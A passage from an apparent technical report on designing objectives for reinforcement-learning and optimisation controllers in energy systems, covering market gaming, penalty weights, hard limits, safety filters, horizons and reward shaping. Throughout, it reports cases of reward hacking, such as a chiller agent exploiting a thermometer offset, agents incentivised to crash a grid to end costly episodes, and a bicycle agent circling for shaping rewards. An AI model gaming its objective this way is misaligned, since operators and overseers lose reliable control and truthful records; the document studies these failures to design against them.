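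Results from more complex markets are still preliminary. *Exploring Market Designs for Enhanced Flexibility Procurement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zobernig, Fanta and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to four markets on a small network by training the agent in stages of increasing difficulty. *Game Theory and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Zonal Ancillary Markets* (2025) reports signs of strategic behaviour among several learning agents but describes its results as not definitive.

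The most direct remedy is to include the grid's limits in the day-ahead price. US markets did this by setting separate prices for individual locations, partly in response to inc-dec gaming. In the example, the northern price would fall to about €30 and the gas plant would have nothing to gain. Europe could move in the same direction by dividing countries into smaller price zones. Holmberg warns that this can make long-term contracts harder to trade and investment riskier, and that regional price differences are politically difficult.

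Germany and Austria reimburse redispatch at estimated cost instead, which removes most of the profit from gaming. Holmberg cites an estimate that redispatch volumes in Germany would rise by 300–700% if generators could set their own prices. But according to Zobernig, cost-based payment is expensive to administer and gives new providers, such as flexible consumers, little reason to take part. Holmberg recommends market prices in general, with regulated payments for individual plants when they have too much market power or too many opportunities for gaming.

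Other proposals would reduce the amount of redispatch. Grid operators could charge location-based network fees, contract the necessary plants before the day-ahead market opens, or get more capacity out of the existing grid. Italy increased the usable capacity of its grid and revised its price zones, and its costs for redispatch and similar measures fell from €1,055 million in 2021 to €63 million in 2022. Holmberg attributes part of the fall to reduced opportunities for gaming.

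*The Role of Demand Flexibility in Addressing Inc-Dec Gaming in Electricity Markets* (Pozzi, Papadaskalopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examines whether flexible consumers could help by competing with generators in redispatch. Its model assumes that these consumers bid honestly. But they could buy more power a day ahead than they need and sell the excess back to the operator, so Holmberg expects them to help only if the rules prevent this.

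### Whose objective fails

An agent that plays the inc-dec game may do exactly what its owner wants by earning more profit. The market designer's objective is the one that fails, as in the earlier example of a bidding agent that withholds capacity. Market designers cannot rely on participants to fix the problem, because a more accurate profit objective would make the agent better at exploiting the market.

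Participants may also dispute what the designer wanted. The Sun Journal reported that Rumford's consultancy denied breaking any rules and said the programme had a design flaw. In the steel mill's case, MISO staff had suggested that planned outages could qualify for payment. FERC rejected this as a defence but considered it when setting the penalty.

The owner's objective can also fail if the agent's reward includes market revenue but not legal risk. Rumford's penalty was more than three times what the mill had received. A company that trains a bidding agent on revenue alone might not notice the omission until a regulator opens an investigation.

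Software also makes it harder to establish intent. FERC's staff based the Rumford case on knowing misrepresentation, and it may be hard to show that anyone knew what a trained agent was doing. In the Linde case, the staff relied on a market rule that requires participants to change their consumption when the operator accepts an offer. Such a rule would probably be easier to apply to automated systems, because a regulator can check compliance without considering intent.

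### Choosing a reference the agent cannot affect

Designers can prevent baseline inflation by calculating the reference from data that the agent cannot affect. For the factory at the start of this section, this could be gas use from before the controller was installed, adjusted for outdoor temperature and production. The controller could then increase its reward only by using less gas. The data used for the adjustments must also be outside the controller's influence. Production, for example, is not a safe input if the controller can influence the production schedule.

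A fixed baseline, however, becomes outdated. Suppose a demand-response programme fixes a factory's baseline at 10 MW. If the factory closes a production line and its normal consumption falls to 8 MW, it gets paid for a 2 MW reduction at every event without doing anything. If it expands to 12 MW, it has to cut 2 MW before it earns anything. Factories with baselines that are too high would stay in the programme, and many of the others would leave.

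With the costs and payments used earlier, extending the baseline's averaging period from ten ordinary days to 60 raises the break-even point from five event days to 30, but the baseline then takes 60 ordinary days to fully reflect a genuine change at the factory. Limiting the number of consecutive event days would also help, because it would stop consumers from preserving an old baseline indefinitely.

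A more sophisticated estimate does not by itself remove customers' incentive to inflate their baselines. *Online Learning for Incentive-Based Demand Response* (2023) considers an operator that learns baselines from customers' behaviour. It notes that customers may interfere with the learning to inflate their baselines, and proposes a scheme that accounts for this. Ellman and Xiao describe other proposals in which customers report their own baselines. The programme leaves some customers out of each event and penalises them if their consumption differs from what they reported. This makes honest reporting worthwhile, but the programme gets no reduction from the customers it leaves out.

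A programme can also drop the baseline and charge customers a price that rises when power is scarce. Customers then pay for any extra consumption and have no baseline to inflate. Ellman and Xiao note that baseline programmes are common partly because they leave customers' tariffs unchanged, which makes regulatory approval easier. Variable prices work best when each customer is too small to affect them. A large consumer that owns generators could still raise the price by using more power, as the agent did in the reactive power market.

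## Penalties, weights and hard limits

An objective function can include everything its designers care about and still produce bad decisions, because the designers also have to decide how much each thing is worth. Most energy controllers handle this with a weighted sum. At each step the controller adds its running cost to a penalty for every requirement it breaks:

total = cost + w₁·v₁ + w₂·v₂ + …

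Each v measures how far the plant is outside a requirement, for example in kelvins below the target temperature. Each weight w converts that distance into the units of the cost. *Optimizing Energy Management of Smart Grid using Reinforcement Learning* (Cestero, Delle Femine et al., 2025) gives a typical example, in which an agent runs a small simulated grid with wind, solar power and a battery. The agent's reward is minus the sum of the energy lost and 100 times the amount by which voltages and line loads exceed their limits. *Hierarchical RL-MPC for Demand Response Scheduling* (2025) treats the operating limits of an industrial process in the same way.

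The weights often come from trial and error. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 79 heating and cooling studies that found 68 reward structures with such weights.

### A penalty is a price

Suppose a heat plant's objective includes a penalty of €0.50 an hour for each kelvin the supply water is below target. Shutting down a boiler saves €12 an hour but leaves the water 10 K below target, which adds a penalty of €5 an hour. The controller shuts the boiler down because doing so improves the objective by €7 an hour. It is working correctly, but the penalty is too low to keep the water at its target temperature.

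Raising the weight to €1.20 per kelvin-hour means the shutdown only breaks even. But if the controller can also turn down a CHP unit, saving €8 an hour and letting the temperature fall by 5 K, doing so is still profitable because the penalty is only €6 an hour.

| Action | Saving per hour | Temperature drop | Net gain at €0.50 | Net gain at €1.20 | Net gain at €1.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down the boiler | €12 | 10 K | €7 | €0 | −€4 |
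| Turn down the CHP unit | €8 | 5 K | €5.50 | €2 | €0 |

A weight slightly above €1.60 per kelvin-hour rules out both actions at today's prices. But if both savings rise by half, turning down the CHP unit saves €2.40 per kelvin-hour and becomes profitable again. A limit of 2 K below target would forbid both actions at any price.

Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what the €0.50 stands for. If a kelvin-hour really costs the factory €0.50 in slower production, shutting down the boiler is the right decision. If an engineer picked the number hoping it would keep the water hot, and cold water spoils €40 of product an hour, the controller has raised the proxy objective and lowered the true one.

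Liebeskind and colleagues simulated a house in Brussels with a heat pump and compared twelve penalty weights for discomfort between 0.02 and 2. At the lowest weights, the best policy under the formula was never to heat. This left the house with 2,390 kelvin-hours of discomfort over two weeks, compared with 59 under an ordinary controller. Their model predictive controller began to heat only at a weight between 0.07 and 0.11, so a designer who chose 0.05 would have got an unheated house. They treat this result as one end of a trade-off and do not call it reward hacking.

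The shape of the penalty matters too. A squared penalty is almost zero for the first fraction of a degree, so the optimiser nearly always allows a small temperature drop. If each kelvin saves €1.20 an hour and the penalty is €0.20 times the square of the drop, the net cost is lowest at a drop of 3 K. A tenfold weight shrinks the drop to 0.3 K, but no finite weight removes it. A cap weakens the penalty for large violations instead. Cestero and colleagues clip the reward at −100 to keep training numerically stable, so once a step's reward has reached −100, a worse violation in that step adds no further penalty.

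### How high the weight has to be

In optimisation theory, the shadow price of a requirement is the amount by which total cost would fall if the requirement were one unit looser. If a penalty grows in proportion to the violation and its weight exceeds the shadow price, it leads to the same plan as a hard limit, provided that some plan meets the limit.

Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, tested this on simulated buildings from the Smart Buildings Challenge, a competition that scores controllers on comfort (weight 0.6), energy cost (0.2) and carbon emissions (0.2). They built two versions of a model predictive controller with the same model and solver. One had to keep every room within its comfort band, and the other was penalized when a room left it. The table gives the scores in thousandths; lower is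 better.

| Treatment of comfort | 30 training scenarios | 48 unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty, weight 100,000 | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty, weight 10,000 | 8.48 | 11.49 |
| Penalty, weight 3,000 | 9.14 | 52.97 |
| Penalty, weight 1,000 | 142.2 | 630.9 |

An engineer who tuned the weight on the training scenarios would choose 10,000, which did slightly better there than the hard limit. On the unseen buildings, it did 3.9% worse than the hard limit overall and 11.6% worse in Phoenix, because the shadow price varies with the building and the climate. A weight of 3,000 looked tolerable in training but was nearly five times worse than the hard limit on the unseen buildings. A weight far above every shadow price is safe, but it has exactly the same effect as the hard limit.

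A penalty does better than a hard limit when comfort is worth little. Chen and colleagues rescored the training runs with smaller weights on comfort. A suitable penalty beat the hard limit at weights below about 0.15, a quarter of the competition's weight, and beat it by 28% at a weight of 0.006. The crossover weight is the shadow price. A hard limit therefore makes sense when meeting the requirement is worth more than what is given up to meet it. The study used one simulator and a controller that planned only five minutes ahead, so the percentages are specific to that setup, but the principle is general.

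In some plants no weight gives the right plan. Suppose a factory tolerates at most 5 kelvin-hours below target per day and has three possible daily plans:

| Plan | Cost per day | Kelvin-hours below target |
|---|---|---|
| A | €100 | 0 |
| B | €95 | 4 |
| C | €80 | 10 |

B is the cheapest plan within the limit. With a penalty, B beats A only if the weight is below €1.25 and beats C only if the weight is above €2.50, so no weight makes B the best plan. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves the same result for a small mathematical example. This can happen whenever the trade-off is not convex, meaning roughly that a middle option is worse than a mixture of the extremes. Machines that can only be on or off easily create such trade-offs.

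Ramirez and colleagues also object that a weight hides the requirement. Everyone can see when someone relaxes a limit from 5 kelvin-hours to 8, but lowering a weight from 1.6 to 1.2 looks like routine tuning, and there is no stated level against which to check the result. This argument is strong in a plant where someone is accountable for the water temperature. Ramirez and colleagues apply it only to non-negotiable requirements and accept penalties for preferences.

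### Letting the weight adjust itself

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the requirements out of the reward. The problem becomes

maximise J(π) subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every requirement i

where J(π) is again the expected return, Cᵢ(π) is the expected total of a separate cost, such as kelvin-hours below target, and dᵢ is the amount the designer allows. The designer chooses dᵢ, which has a physical meaning, and no longer has to choose a weight.

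The usual way to solve this is the Lagrangian method, which learns the weight during training:

1. Start with a weight λ, often zero.
2. Train the policy for a while on the reward minus λ times the violation.
3. Measure the average violation C and set λ to max(0, λ + η(C − d)), where η is a small step size.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the policy and the weight settle.

With a limit of 5 kelvin-hours a day, a starting weight of €0.50 and a step size of 0.05, a policy that accumulates 13 kelvin-hours in a day raises the weight to €0.90. If the next policy accumulates only 3, the weight falls to €0.80. Ramirez and colleagues point out that an ordinary fixed penalty is the special case with a step size of zero.

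The method limits only the average violation, so a single day can far exceed the limit. With the three plans above, it pushes the weight towards €2, where A and C are equally good, and the policy can then alternate between them. The average violation is exactly 5 kelvin-hours and the average cost is €90, less than B's, but every second day the factory gets twice the cold water it can tolerate. Averages are even less suitable for a power line, because spare capacity in one hour does not cool a line that overheated in the hour before. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026), which trains an agent to reconfigure a power grid, nevertheless enforces its safety constraint only in expectation.

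The limit must also be achievable, or the weight will not settle. Liebeskind and colleagues trained two Lagrangian controllers for the house in Brussels with a limit of zero violations. Some training episodes started outside the comfort band, and the house had no cooling, so no policy could meet that limit. The weight rose in every run until it hit its cap of 100. These controllers used about 30% more energy than the same learners with a fixed weight of 2, the highest on the researchers' scale, and had 11% to 43% less discomfort. The cap the researchers chose largely determined the result, although the method was supposed to spare them from choosing a weight.

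When the limit is achievable, a Lagrangian method can help by adjusting the penalty weight during training. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave simulated underwater vehicles a power budget. The Lagrangian method cut power use by 14% to 65% compared with an agent trained without a budget. A fixed penalty sometimes increased power use, by 6% in one hovering task, partly because it penalised the size of the thruster commands rather than the power the thrusters drew. Engineers who penalise pump speed to save electricity could make the same mistake.

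### Masks and filters

A designer can also leave the reward unchanged and prevent unsafe actions directly. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) distinguishes three ways to do this. Action masking lets the agent choose only among safe actions. Action replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, such as one from a backup controller. Action projection changes an unsafe action to the nearest safe one.

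The Darmstadt factory's rule against stopping a CHP unit within three hours of its start is a mask. *STEMS* (2025) used projection to keep batteries in simulated buildings at safe charge levels. *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control* (2024) used projection on real equipment in a home energy system. The controller chose new settings every 15 minutes, and the safety layer checked them against the grid connection's limit every five seconds, so it could react to a sudden, unexpected load.

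A limit on the actions themselves, such as a minimum running time, holds at every step whatever the agent has learned, but a limit on a future temperature is only as reliable as the prediction behind it. The prediction also has to reach far enough ahead. If a heat store is almost empty and demand will peak in an hour, every action may look safe now even though there may be no safe action left when the peak arrives. Krasowski and colleagues therefore count an action as provably safe only if it leads to states that still have a safe action available. Proving this takes a model that covers all the relevant behaviour of the real plant, including uncertainties, and using such a model also rules out some actions that would have been safe.

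| Method | What it guarantees | What the guarantee needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | Nothing; violations have a price | – |
| Lagrangian method | Average violation stays within the limit | Successful training, an achievable limit, and operation that resembles training |
| Mask on actions | The limit holds at every step | A correct list of permitted actions |
| Filter on predicted states | The limit holds at every step | A correct prediction that looks far enough ahead |

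*Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning* (2022) compared a filter with a penalty in a small power system that had to keep enough battery charge to survive being cut off from the main grid. The largest violation was 0.00000006 with the filter on, which is rounding error in the solver, and 0.67 for an agent trained with a penalty. When the researchers removed the relevant part of the filter from the agent that had trained with it, the largest violation was 0.40. The agent had learned a little caution from training with the filter, but most of the protection came from the filter itself. *Learning When to Act* (2026) found a similar contrast outside energy. An override prevented all violations in its simulations, while a Lagrangian penalty on the same condition led to violation rates of up to 35%.

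Chen and colleagues also trained agents on the competition buildings, using a fixed penalty, a Lagrangian penalty and projection. The table gives losses in thousandths per step; lower is better.

| Treatment | Comfort loss, 400,000 steps | Comfort loss, 3 million steps | Total loss, 400,000 steps | Total loss, 3 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 5.7 | 21.2 | 49.9 | 47.1 |
| Lagrangian | 2.2 | 1.6 | 46.6 | 28.0 |
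| Projection | 0.10 | 0.13 | 43.7 | 57.2 |

The agent never learned to keep the rooms comfortable under the fixed penalty, although the penalty's weight was about four times the shadow price and the best policy under it would have kept them comfortable. A correct weight is therefore not enough if the agent cannot learn from it. Chen and colleagues suspect the signal was too weak because a single reward covered all the rooms in a building, which diluted the effect of each one.

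Projection kept the rooms comfortable from the start, but with longer training the agent's energy use and emissions got worse. The researchers have not found the cause. It may be that training evaluates the action the agent proposed, while the building receives the corrected one. On two standard control tasks, Krasowski and colleagues found that agents trained better when the reward also included a penalty each time the filter changed an action.

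The ranking of the three learning agents is uncertain because each method had only two long runs. The gap between the agents and model predictive control is much larger. On the competition's hidden test buildings, model predictive control with the hard limit scored 0.012, while the agents, at an earlier stage of training, scored between 0.035 and 0.059.

### Two chiller plants

The most informative field test of hard limits in reinforcement learning is still the one in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022). Researchers from DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building controls, used an agent to control the chiller plants of a university campus and of a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. A chiller plant cools the water that cools the air in the buildings, and releases the heat outdoors through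 cooling towers.

Every five minutes, the agent chose 12 settings, such as the temperature of the water leaving each chiller and the number of pumps to run. Its reward was minus the energy the plant used in those five minutes. On that reward alone, the best policy would be to switch everything off. The team prevented this with constraints outside the reward: 59 on the agent's actions and 24 on sensor readings. The agent worked as follows:

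1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied all the constraints on actions.
2. For each combination, ten neural networks predicted average power over the next 15 minutes, and the highest or lowest value that each constrained sensor would reach.
3. It discarded every combination for which μ + ασ exceeded the sensor's limit, where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their spread (standard deviation) and α was set to 1. For lower limits, the margin works in the other direction.
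4. From the rest, it usually chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again adding the spread as a margin. In 5% of cases it tried a promising combination about which the networks disagreed, in order to learn more.

Suppose the water may not exceed 45 °F (7.2 °C) and the average prediction is 44.5 °F. The combination passes if the spread is 0.3 °F but fails if it is 0.8 °F. The ten networks have the same design but different random starting values, so they tend to disagree where they have seen little data. The margin therefore grows where the prediction is least reliable. The margin offers less protection against an error that all ten networks share.

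Luo and colleagues considered penalizing violations of the sensor limits. Small violations were acceptable, but the team found it "very hard to elicit specific penalty values". They also considered it impossible to guarantee that future readings would stay within the limits. As a compromise, they used a filter that keeps readings within the limits if the predictions are right.

Each test lasted three months. The agent and the plant's existing rules took turns, usually a day at a time, and the team compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The agent saved about 9% of the energy in one test and 13% in the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) assigns the 9% to the university and the 13% to the mixed-use complex. The comparison was fair because engineers had tuned the existing rules beforehand. In the test that Luo and colleagues report in detail, the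 agent met the sensor limits about as often as the rules did, though neither always met them.

Writing the constraints was a large part of the work. The facility managers could tell at a glance whether a situation was unacceptable, but they had never had to list every such situation in advance. Some constraints contradicted each other, so the filter discarded all the candidates and the plant went back to its old rules. In other cases, the team noticed that the plant did something useful under its old rules that the constraints forbade the agent to do. The team and Trane relaxed these constraints together. The plant also went back to its old rules when a violation exceeded a set tolerance, and the operators could switch the agent off at any time.

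The predictions also needed manual work. Chillers could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so the agent would have had to predict whether one fewer chiller would be enough for the next two hours. Its networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so the team used fixed rules to set the number of chillers. In early versions, the networks' predictions often did not depend on the agent's settings at all. The old rules had hardly varied these settings, so the networks could predict the plant's past behaviour well without them. A filter built on such a network cannot distinguish safe settings from unsafe ones. The team gave the networks fewer and better inputs, trained them only on data from the agent's own operation, and tested whether their predictions responded to each setting as engineers expected.

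Luo and colleagues report that their agent sometimes tried to run the shared supply water as warm as possible, up to its limit of 45 °F. The limit applied to a thermometer in the shared pipe, which read 2 °F lower than the one inside the chiller. The agent learned to ask the chiller for 47 °F so that the shared thermometer would show 45 °F. Luo and colleagues list this as an improvement, and it saves energy and harms nobody if the shared thermometer is right. If the shared thermometer had drifted, however, the building would get water at 47 °F while the records showed full compliance. When a controller runs exactly at a limit, even a small sensor error can cause a violation, so the limit needs a margin at least as large as the likely error.

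### What hard limits cost

Penalties are simple because they need no model of the plant and work with any standard learning algorithm. They also still work when the requirement cannot be met, for instance on a cold morning before the building has warmed up. With a hard limit, the problem then has no solution, but with a penalty, being 1 K too cold still scores better than being 5 K too cold. Chen and colleagues gave their hard-limit controller a fallback for such moments, which first makes the violation as small as possible and then minimises cost.

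Hard limits can also use a lot of energy for little extra comfort. In the house in Brussels, avoiding one more kelvin-hour of discomfort took about a hundred times as much energy with the strictest controllers as with weights in the middle of the range. The strict version of the model predictive controller used 7% more energy than the version with a weight of 2, and reduced discomfort from 6.5 to 4.3 kelvin-hours over two weeks, a difference few residents would notice. The ordinary controller used more energy than either version and left 59 kelvin-hours of discomfort, but it had no forecasts, while both versions had perfect ones.

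These findings are hard to compare with experience elsewhere because researchers report comfort in incompatible ways. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) gives three examples: an effect on comfort of less than 0.5 °C, temperatures within 1.2 °C of the setpoint, and a predicted share of dissatisfied occupants below 10%. It recommends that designers state the permitted range and report violations in the same terms as the guarantee they claim.

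Designers can combine a hard limit with a weighted penalty. Suppose the heat plant's target is 70 °C and the factory can work, less efficiently, down to 65 °C. The designers can set a hard limit at 65 °C and charge €1.60 per kelvin-hour between 65 and 70 °C, if that is roughly what the lost efficiency costs. The limit then rules out shutting down the boiler at any energy price, because that would cool the water to 60 °C. The penalty still allows turning down the CHP unit in hours when this saves more than €8. The weight only needs to be roughly right, because a bad weight cannot make the water colder than 65 °C as long as the limit holds.

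## Horizons, episode endings and intermediate rewards

An objective function also determines when costs and rewards count. Even with the right weights and limits, a plant can run badly if its software ignores everything beyond its planning horizon, or if an agent can avoid future costs by ending the episode.

### The end of the horizon

Suppose a battery holds 10 MWh shortly before midnight and cannot recharge before tomorrow evening. Electricity sells for €60 per megawatt-hour now and will sell for €150 at tomorrow evening's peak (invented figures). If the objective covers a single day, energy left at midnight adds nothing to the score, so the controller sells all of it now for €600. Waiting for the peak would have earned €1,500. The controller would have sold even at €1 per megawatt-hour, because any income raises its score.

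In general, such a controller maximises

Σₜ pₜ·xₜ + V(s_T)

where pₜ is the price in hour t, xₜ is the energy sold in that hour (negative when the battery buys), s_T is the energy left at the end, and V is the value that the objective gives to this energy. An objective that omits V sets it to zero.

The most direct remedy is to include a value for stored energy. At €150 per megawatt-hour, the controller in the example waits for the peak. Hydropower planners do the same for reservoirs and call the figure the water value. The right value is hard to set. If the price falls to €40 overnight and the battery can refill then, a megawatt-hour at midnight is worth only €40, its replacement cost. Selling at €60 is the right decision in that case, and a value of €150 would prevent it. A value of €200 is worse. The controller does not sell even at the peak and buys at any price below €200, while each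 day's plan credits it with €2,000 for a full battery that never earns anything. A single figure is also too crude if the battery can deliver only 5 MWh during the peak, because the other 5 MWh will sell for less.

A designer can instead require a final level, such as 10 MWh at midnight. This needs no estimate of tomorrow's prices, but the requirement stays the same whatever the price is tonight. If tonight's price jumps to €300, the controller still saves the 10 MWh for a later peak that pays half as much.

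Another remedy is the rolling horizon of model predictive control. If it covers 24 hours, the plan made at 11 p.m. includes tomorrow's peak, so the controller keeps the energy. The plan still empties the battery by its last hour, but the controller never reaches that hour because the horizon keeps moving forward. This works if the horizon is long compared with the time energy stays in the store, so 24 hours is too short for a system that should store heat on Saturday for Monday morning.

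Combining a rolling horizon with a required final level can prevent the system from ever reaching that level. Suppose a heat store loses a little heat every hour, gas always costs the same, and each plan must end with a full store in 24 hours. The cheapest plan is to fill the store as late as possible. When the controller replans an hour later, the deadline is also an hour later, so it postpones filling again. The store stays empty even though every plan meets the requirement.

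Engineers can test for end effects by adding a day to the horizon and checking whether today's decisions change. If a longer horizon is impractical, they can leave the affected decisions to fixed rules, as Luo and colleagues did for the number of chillers.

Reinforcement learning has the same problem when training assumes that no rewards follow the end of an episode. If the agent's inputs include the time left, it will learn to drain its energy store before the episode ends. Otherwise it gets inconsistent feedback, because the same state is sometimes followed by more rewards and sometimes is not. The usual remedy is to distinguish a time limit from a real end to the task. At a time limit, the training algorithm adds the agent's estimate of the rewards still to come. This gives the stored energy a value, which is only as accurate as the estimate.

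### The discount factor as a horizon

Discounting gives a reinforcement learning agent a more gradual horizon. If a battery buys a megawatt-hour at price c and sells it k steps later at price p, the trade improves the objective only when

γᵏ · p > c

ignoring storage losses. How far ahead this lets the agent plan depends on the length of a step. The table shows how much of its value a later reward keeps with a discount factor of 0.99.

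| Step length | 8 hours ahead | 1 day ahead | 1 week ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 79% | 18% |
| 15 minutes | 72% | 38% | 0.1% |
| 5 minutes | 38% | 6% | almost nothing |

Suppose electricity costs €50 at night and sells for €120 eight hours later. The agent discounts the later sale to €111 with hourly steps and to €87 with 15-minute steps, so it buys in both cases. With five-minute steps it discounts the sale to €46 and leaves the battery empty, although the prices and the battery are the same. Even with hourly steps, the agent can't exploit weekly price cycles. It treats buying electricity on Sunday for €50 and selling it on Friday for €120 as a loss, because it discounts the sale to €36.

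A discount factor copied from another project can therefore have a different effect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation* (Meng, Xu and Zhu, 2025) uses 0.99 for episodes of at most three steps, where discounting hardly matters. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) uses the same value on a simulated grid that advances in five-minute steps. Its agents act only when a power line carries more than 95% of its limit, so it is harder to tell how far ahead they plan.

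It is safer to base the discount factor on the time scale of the plant. If a reward n steps ahead should keep a share w of its value, the discount factor is w^(1/n). Keeping 95% over a day of five-minute steps requires a discount factor of about 0.9998. Interest rates do not justify a lower one, since 7% a year corresponds to about 0.99999 per hour. The practical reason for a lower one is that learning gets harder as the discount factor approaches 1, because the return then depends on thousands of later steps, most of which have little to do with the action the agent is evaluating.

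### Ending the run to stop the costs

Many simulators end an episode when the plant fails, which also stops the agent from accumulating penalties. Suppose an agent runs a power grid for up to 168 hours. It receives a reward of −1 for every hour of operation and −50 for a blackout, which ends the episode. The agent scores higher by causing a blackout immediately (−50) than by running the grid for the whole week (−168).

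Discounting reduces the cost of the full week but does not solve the problem. At 0.99 an hour, the week scores

−(1 − 0.99¹⁶⁸) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ −81.5

which is still worse than −50. Whether a blackout pays depends on how much of the episode is left. With this discount factor, it pays when more than about 69 hours remain. An agent trained and tested on two-day episodes would therefore keep the grid running, and the fault would appear only when someone lengthened the episodes.

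There are several ways to repair the reward. The scores below are all discounted at 0.99 an hour.

| Change to the reward | Immediate blackout | Full week |
|---|---|---|
| None | −50 | −81.5 |
| Raise the blackout penalty to 200 | −200 | −81.5 |
| Add 2 to the reward for every hour of operation | −50 | +81.5 |
| After a blackout, charge 2 an hour until the week ends | −213 | −81.5 |

If the cost per step is never more than c, a blackout penalty above c/(1 − γ), which here is 100, is large enough for episodes of any length. Adding a constant to every reward works because episodes can end early, so the constant rewards the agent for lasting longer. It would change nothing if all episodes had the same length. Continuing to penalize the agent for the rest of the week after a blackout is the most realistic option, because customers go on suffering after the blackout starts.

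*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a general version of this result for an idealised agent that knows how its environment works and plans perfectly. The formula in effect gives the state after an ending a reward of zero, so the agent seeks an ending if rewards are always negative and an ending is certainly available, and avoids one if rewards are never negative.

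### Warnings and observed cases

Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025), in *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, warn that an agent with mostly negative rewards might learn to crash the grid early. They present this as a risk and do not report having seen it. Their own reward is 0 for an invalid action and otherwise

(maximum loss − actual loss) / maximum loss

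where the maximum loss is the value of all the electricity generated and the actual loss is the value of what does not reach consumers. The reward lies between 0 and 1, so a blackout always costs the agent future income.

This repair also changes what the agent optimises. Both losses use the same electricity price, so it cancels out unless it is zero, leaving the share of generated electricity that reaches consumers as the reward. A megawatt-hour lost when electricity is expensive therefore counts no more than one lost when it is cheap. Survival also outweighs efficiency. If the grid delivers 97% of its electricity, surviving one more step adds as much reward as cutting losses by one percentage point for 97 steps. That seems a reasonable priority for a power grid, but an engineer who mainly wants lower losses should know about it.

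Most of the reward functions in van der Sar and colleagues' survey are positive in normal operation. Many add a penalty of 0.5 to 300 for a blackout, and two give a bonus of 500 for completing an episode. The simplest gives 1 for every step survived. The researchers trained agents with six reward functions on a grid with 14 substations. On average, the agents survived between 84% and 89% of the time steps, and the simplest reward did about as well as the others. They conclude that the choice of reward function has minimal impact. This fits the agents trained under normal conditions, but it is too strong for those trained against a simulated attacker. When tested without the attacker, those agents survived between 45% and 74% of the steps, depending on the reward.

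A large penalty for ending the episode can also work. In *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026), ten agents scored between −5,000 and −7,000 per episode early in training because they kept triggering such a penalty. All of them learned to avoid it and finished with positive scores. The experiment does not show how they would have behaved with a smaller penalty. *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) makes rewards grow with the logarithm of time, so later steps are worth more than earlier ones.

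Partial failures can create the same incentive. Meng and colleagues simulate grids that break up into islands, and their reward counts generation costs only on islands that still have power, so losing an island lowers the counted cost. Two other terms in the reward discourage this. On the smaller of their two grids, losing an island with 20% of the load incurs penalties of 400 and reduces the reward for a successful episode by about 630. Meng and colleagues chose the constants to give all parts of the reward a similar size, so the saved generation cost is unlikely to outweigh both terms.

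Experiments outside energy provide clearer evidence. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) studies agents that earn rewards for behaving like an expert. The agents failed to learn the task when rewards were always negative and an episode could end in several ways. The paper also describes how, when rewards are always positive, an agent with a task to finish can gain by not finishing it. A controller that earns a positive reward for every minute of a boiler's start-up would have the same incentive to prolong the start-up.

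*Learning to Locomote* (2020) varied the bonus that a simulated walking robot received for each time step it had not fallen. Without a bonus, the robot struggled to learn even a basic walk. A bonus of 1 worked best. With a bonus of 5, the learning algorithm exploited the bonus and neglected the other parts of the reward. An agent controlling a power grid might similarly run expensive reserve plants all the time if its survival bonus were too large.

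Engineers can also avoid ending episodes early. Lademann and colleagues explain that in the Darmstadt heat network, control switches to the old rules at a temperature limit, but the run continues and the agent resumes once the temperature recovers. Where a simulator has to end the episode, it helps to report survival time separately from the reward, because a deliberate crash would then be obvious. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Fabrizio et al., 2025) uses survival time as its measure of performance.

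### Rewards for progress

An agent that fills a heat store at noon may not receive a reward for it until the evening, so it takes a long time to learn that filling the store was a good idea. Designers can speed up learning by adding rewards for progress along the way, a practice called reward shaping.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer to the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward each time it approached the goal. The factory that rewarded weekly gas savings but ignored increases made the same mistake.

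A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid it. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which assigns a number to every state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding this term leaves the optimal policy unchanged, whatever the potential. To see why, add up the discounted extra rewards over T steps:

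(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. What remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In a process that never ends, the discounted potential of the latest state shrinks to zero over time, provided γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. The remaining shaping term depends only on the starting state, which the agent cannot change, so shaping adds the same amount to the return of every policy from that state.

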